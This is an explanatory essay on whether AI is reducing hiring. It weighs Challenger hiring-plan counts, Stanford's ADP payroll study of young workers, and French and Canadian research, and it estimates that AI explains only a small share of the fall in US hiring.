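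Employers occasionally explain publicly why they are not hiring. Gizmodo reported that the global chairman of PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, said the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because it now had AI. PwC has the same incentive to impress, especially since it advises other companies on technology.

### Technology's empty entry

Challenger counted no hiring plans at technology companies in January 2026, after counting 258,599 in 2025. These counts alone do not establish that AI had stopped their hiring, even though these companies build AI and were early to use it.

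Amazon's 250,000 holiday jobs made up 97% of the hiring plans technology companies announced in 2025. Without them, the companies announced only 8,599 that year, including 2,780 in January. From February to August they averaged about 400 a month, so a month with none was a small change.

Technology companies' hiring plans also recovered within months, with 11,250 announced in May 2026 alone. AI did not become less capable or less widely used that spring, so it is unlikely to be the main reason no technology hiring plans were recorded in January.

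Technology companies also announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, more than any other industry and 16% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI may be one reason for both the cuts and the new jobs, but Challenger's industry totals cannot show this because they do not list occupations.

### Three ways AI could reduce hiring

Suppose an insurer that usually hires ten claims handlers a year hires none this year. AI software may already be doing the work. Or the insurer may expect software to do it soon and not want to train people it might have to dismiss, which would be employer caution caused by uncertainty about technology rather than tariffs. The insurer may also have spent so much on AI that it cannot afford new staff, even for jobs that AI cannot do.

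| How AI reduces hiring | Where hiring falls | When hiring recovers |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | In jobs AI can already do, at employers that use it | If demand for the work grows enough |
| Employers wait to see what AI will do | In jobs AI may soon do, even at employers that do not use it yet | When employers know which workers they still need |
| Spending on AI replaces spending on staff | In any job, at employers that spend heavily on AI | When the spending falls or pays off |

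The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare each employer's hiring, job by job, with its use of AI and its spending on it. A fall in hiring at companies that do not yet use AI would suggest they were waiting, while if companies with large AI budgets hired fewer electricians or receptionists, that would suggest AI spending was holding hiring down.

Difficulty hiring can also lead companies to spend on AI. RBC, a Canadian bank, describes US companies that invest in technology to make up for rising wages and a shrinking supply of workers.

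The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes that AI can also increase hiring by making workers more productive and so raising demand for them. An insurer that handles claims more cheaply might win more customers and need more staff. The Treasury says studies cannot yet determine the total effect on employment.

### Young workers on US payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence. The three Stanford University researchers analyzed ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how easily large language models such as those behind ChatGPT could automate the work.

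Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations ended at 89% of its starting level, 19% lower than the 110% it would have reached if it had kept pace with the others. This is the gap the researchers report, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

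Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%.

The gap among young workers came from hiring. Separation rates fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If employers had been replacing their young staff with AI, separations in the most exposed occupations should have risen.

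Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to the model. The researchers found no similar pattern where users mostly had it help with their own work.

This makes spending on AI an unlikely explanation for the gap, because a squeezed budget should affect hiring for all kinds of jobs. The gap could still mean either that AI is doing the work or that employers are waiting to hire, since they would be most likely to wait in the same occupations.

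#### Interest rates and earlier overhiring

When the researchers published their first version in August 2025, critics quickly offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so a hiring slump caused by expensive borrowing could look like an effect of AI.

The researchers replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed group, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates reduced the difference to 17.8 points.

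That adjustment is not conclusive. It relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, so it may miss what higher rates did to office jobs after 2022. The timing is a better argument for the researchers, because the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

Earlier overhiring is also a plausible explanation, especially in technology. But removing computer occupations from the data barely changed the result, and removing technology companies reduced it only slightly.

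Companies in other industries may have overhired too. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had erased the earlier rise by about November 2022. If employers had just been correcting their overhiring, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

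These replies strengthen the case that AI was a cause but do not prove that it caused the whole gap. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers adjusted for changes in total employment at each company. With that adjustment, the decline in exposed occupations became significant only in 2024, and they concluded that other factors had at least partly caused the earlier decline.

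#### Weaknesses in the US result

Adjusting for education matters much more than adjusting for interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from about 18 points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

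The result is also much weaker in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the difference in job growth between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, it was 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error. ADP's sample has a higher share of large companies than the economy as a whole, so the effect may be real in that sample but smaller elsewhere.

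The low-hire labor market could have caused some of the gap. Many jobs exposed to AI require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later. When hiring slows everywhere, these occupations lose more of their young workers, because older workers already have their jobs. However, the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which suggests the hiring slowdown is not the whole explanation.

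### France and Canada

French researchers found a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, a paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

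Fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies. This is some evidence against the idea that AI spending leaves less money for staff, but companies that adopt AI early may already have been growing faster.

Remote work makes the French result harder to interpret. Junior hiring in office occupations fell by 28%, and jobs that people can do from home also tend to be easier to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026). Some employers may have hired fewer beginners because training them remotely is difficult. In the US data, adjusting for remote work reduced the difference only slightly, from 17.9 points to between 15 and 17.

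Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, based on labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI had been the main cause, the larger fall should have been in the second group.

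The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but AI may not be the cause. The rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, one of the researchers, said companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had become less likely to find work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while workers in both groups still left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, according to The Logic.

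The two Canadian results can both be right. Statistics Canada measured hires relative to employment, while the central bank measured the chance that an unemployed person would find a job. If more people look for the same number of office jobs, the hiring rate stays the same but each applicant has a lower chance of being hired. The central bank also used a baseline from before the pandemic, so some of the change may predate ChatGPT.

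### What employers expect from AI

Surveys of European employers do not suggest that AI had greatly reduced their need for staff by early 2026. Euro-area manufacturing and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth (Banque de France, 2026). Construction and trade showed no clear pattern.

Companies were less positive about later years. The French central bank surveyed about 7,000 companies between late February and early April 2026. About two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Genre and Parpais report that companies expected generative AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

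A company that expects to need fewer people in three years has a reason to hold off on permanent hires now. This could explain the French fall in permanent contracts, although AI doing the work could also explain it. US employers may have less reason to wait, since they can generally dismiss workers more easily than French employers can.

### How much of the fall in hiring AI could explain

The Stanford figures allow a rough estimate of AI's effect on US hiring. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, so young workers in those groups were less than 6% of all employees. Their employment grew 21 percentage points less than their peers', which amounts to about 1.2% of total employment over 43 months, or 0.03% a month.

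The US hires rate was 0.6 percentage points lower in 2025 than before the pandemic. The effect on hires would be larger than 0.03 points, because employers also do not need to replace workers they never hired. But even if AI had caused the entire gap and the effect on hires were three times as large, at 0.09 points, it would explain only about a sixth of the fall in the hires rate.

This estimate compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so it misses any effect of AI that reduces hiring in both, such as a company freezing all recruitment to pay for data centers. It also leaves out older workers, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of an effect on them.

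The timing of Challenger's hiring plans also fits poorly with AI as the main cause. The run of very low monthly counts began in December 2023, about when the adjusted Stanford figures began to show a decline. But hiring plans started to recover in February 2026, while the gap for young workers kept widening until at least June. If AI had been the main reason for the low counts, they should have stayed low or fallen further.

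### AI and hiring plans in November 2026

Employers cited AI for 28% of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That was about 21,000 cuts, nearly three times as many as they attributed to AI in January. Andy Challenger said that consumer products companies and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and that they connected it with long-term plans for organizing their work.

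Some of these cuts may take years. Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that Procter & Gamble planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record for their industry.

Hiring plans for the year were nevertheless up 36%, and announced job cuts were down 41%. Employers as a whole could therefore blame AI for more cuts while announcing more jobs. But much of the increase in hiring plans probably came from holiday jobs, which are little help to a graduate who wants an office job at an insurer. AI could be reducing the hiring of such graduates even when total hiring plans rise.
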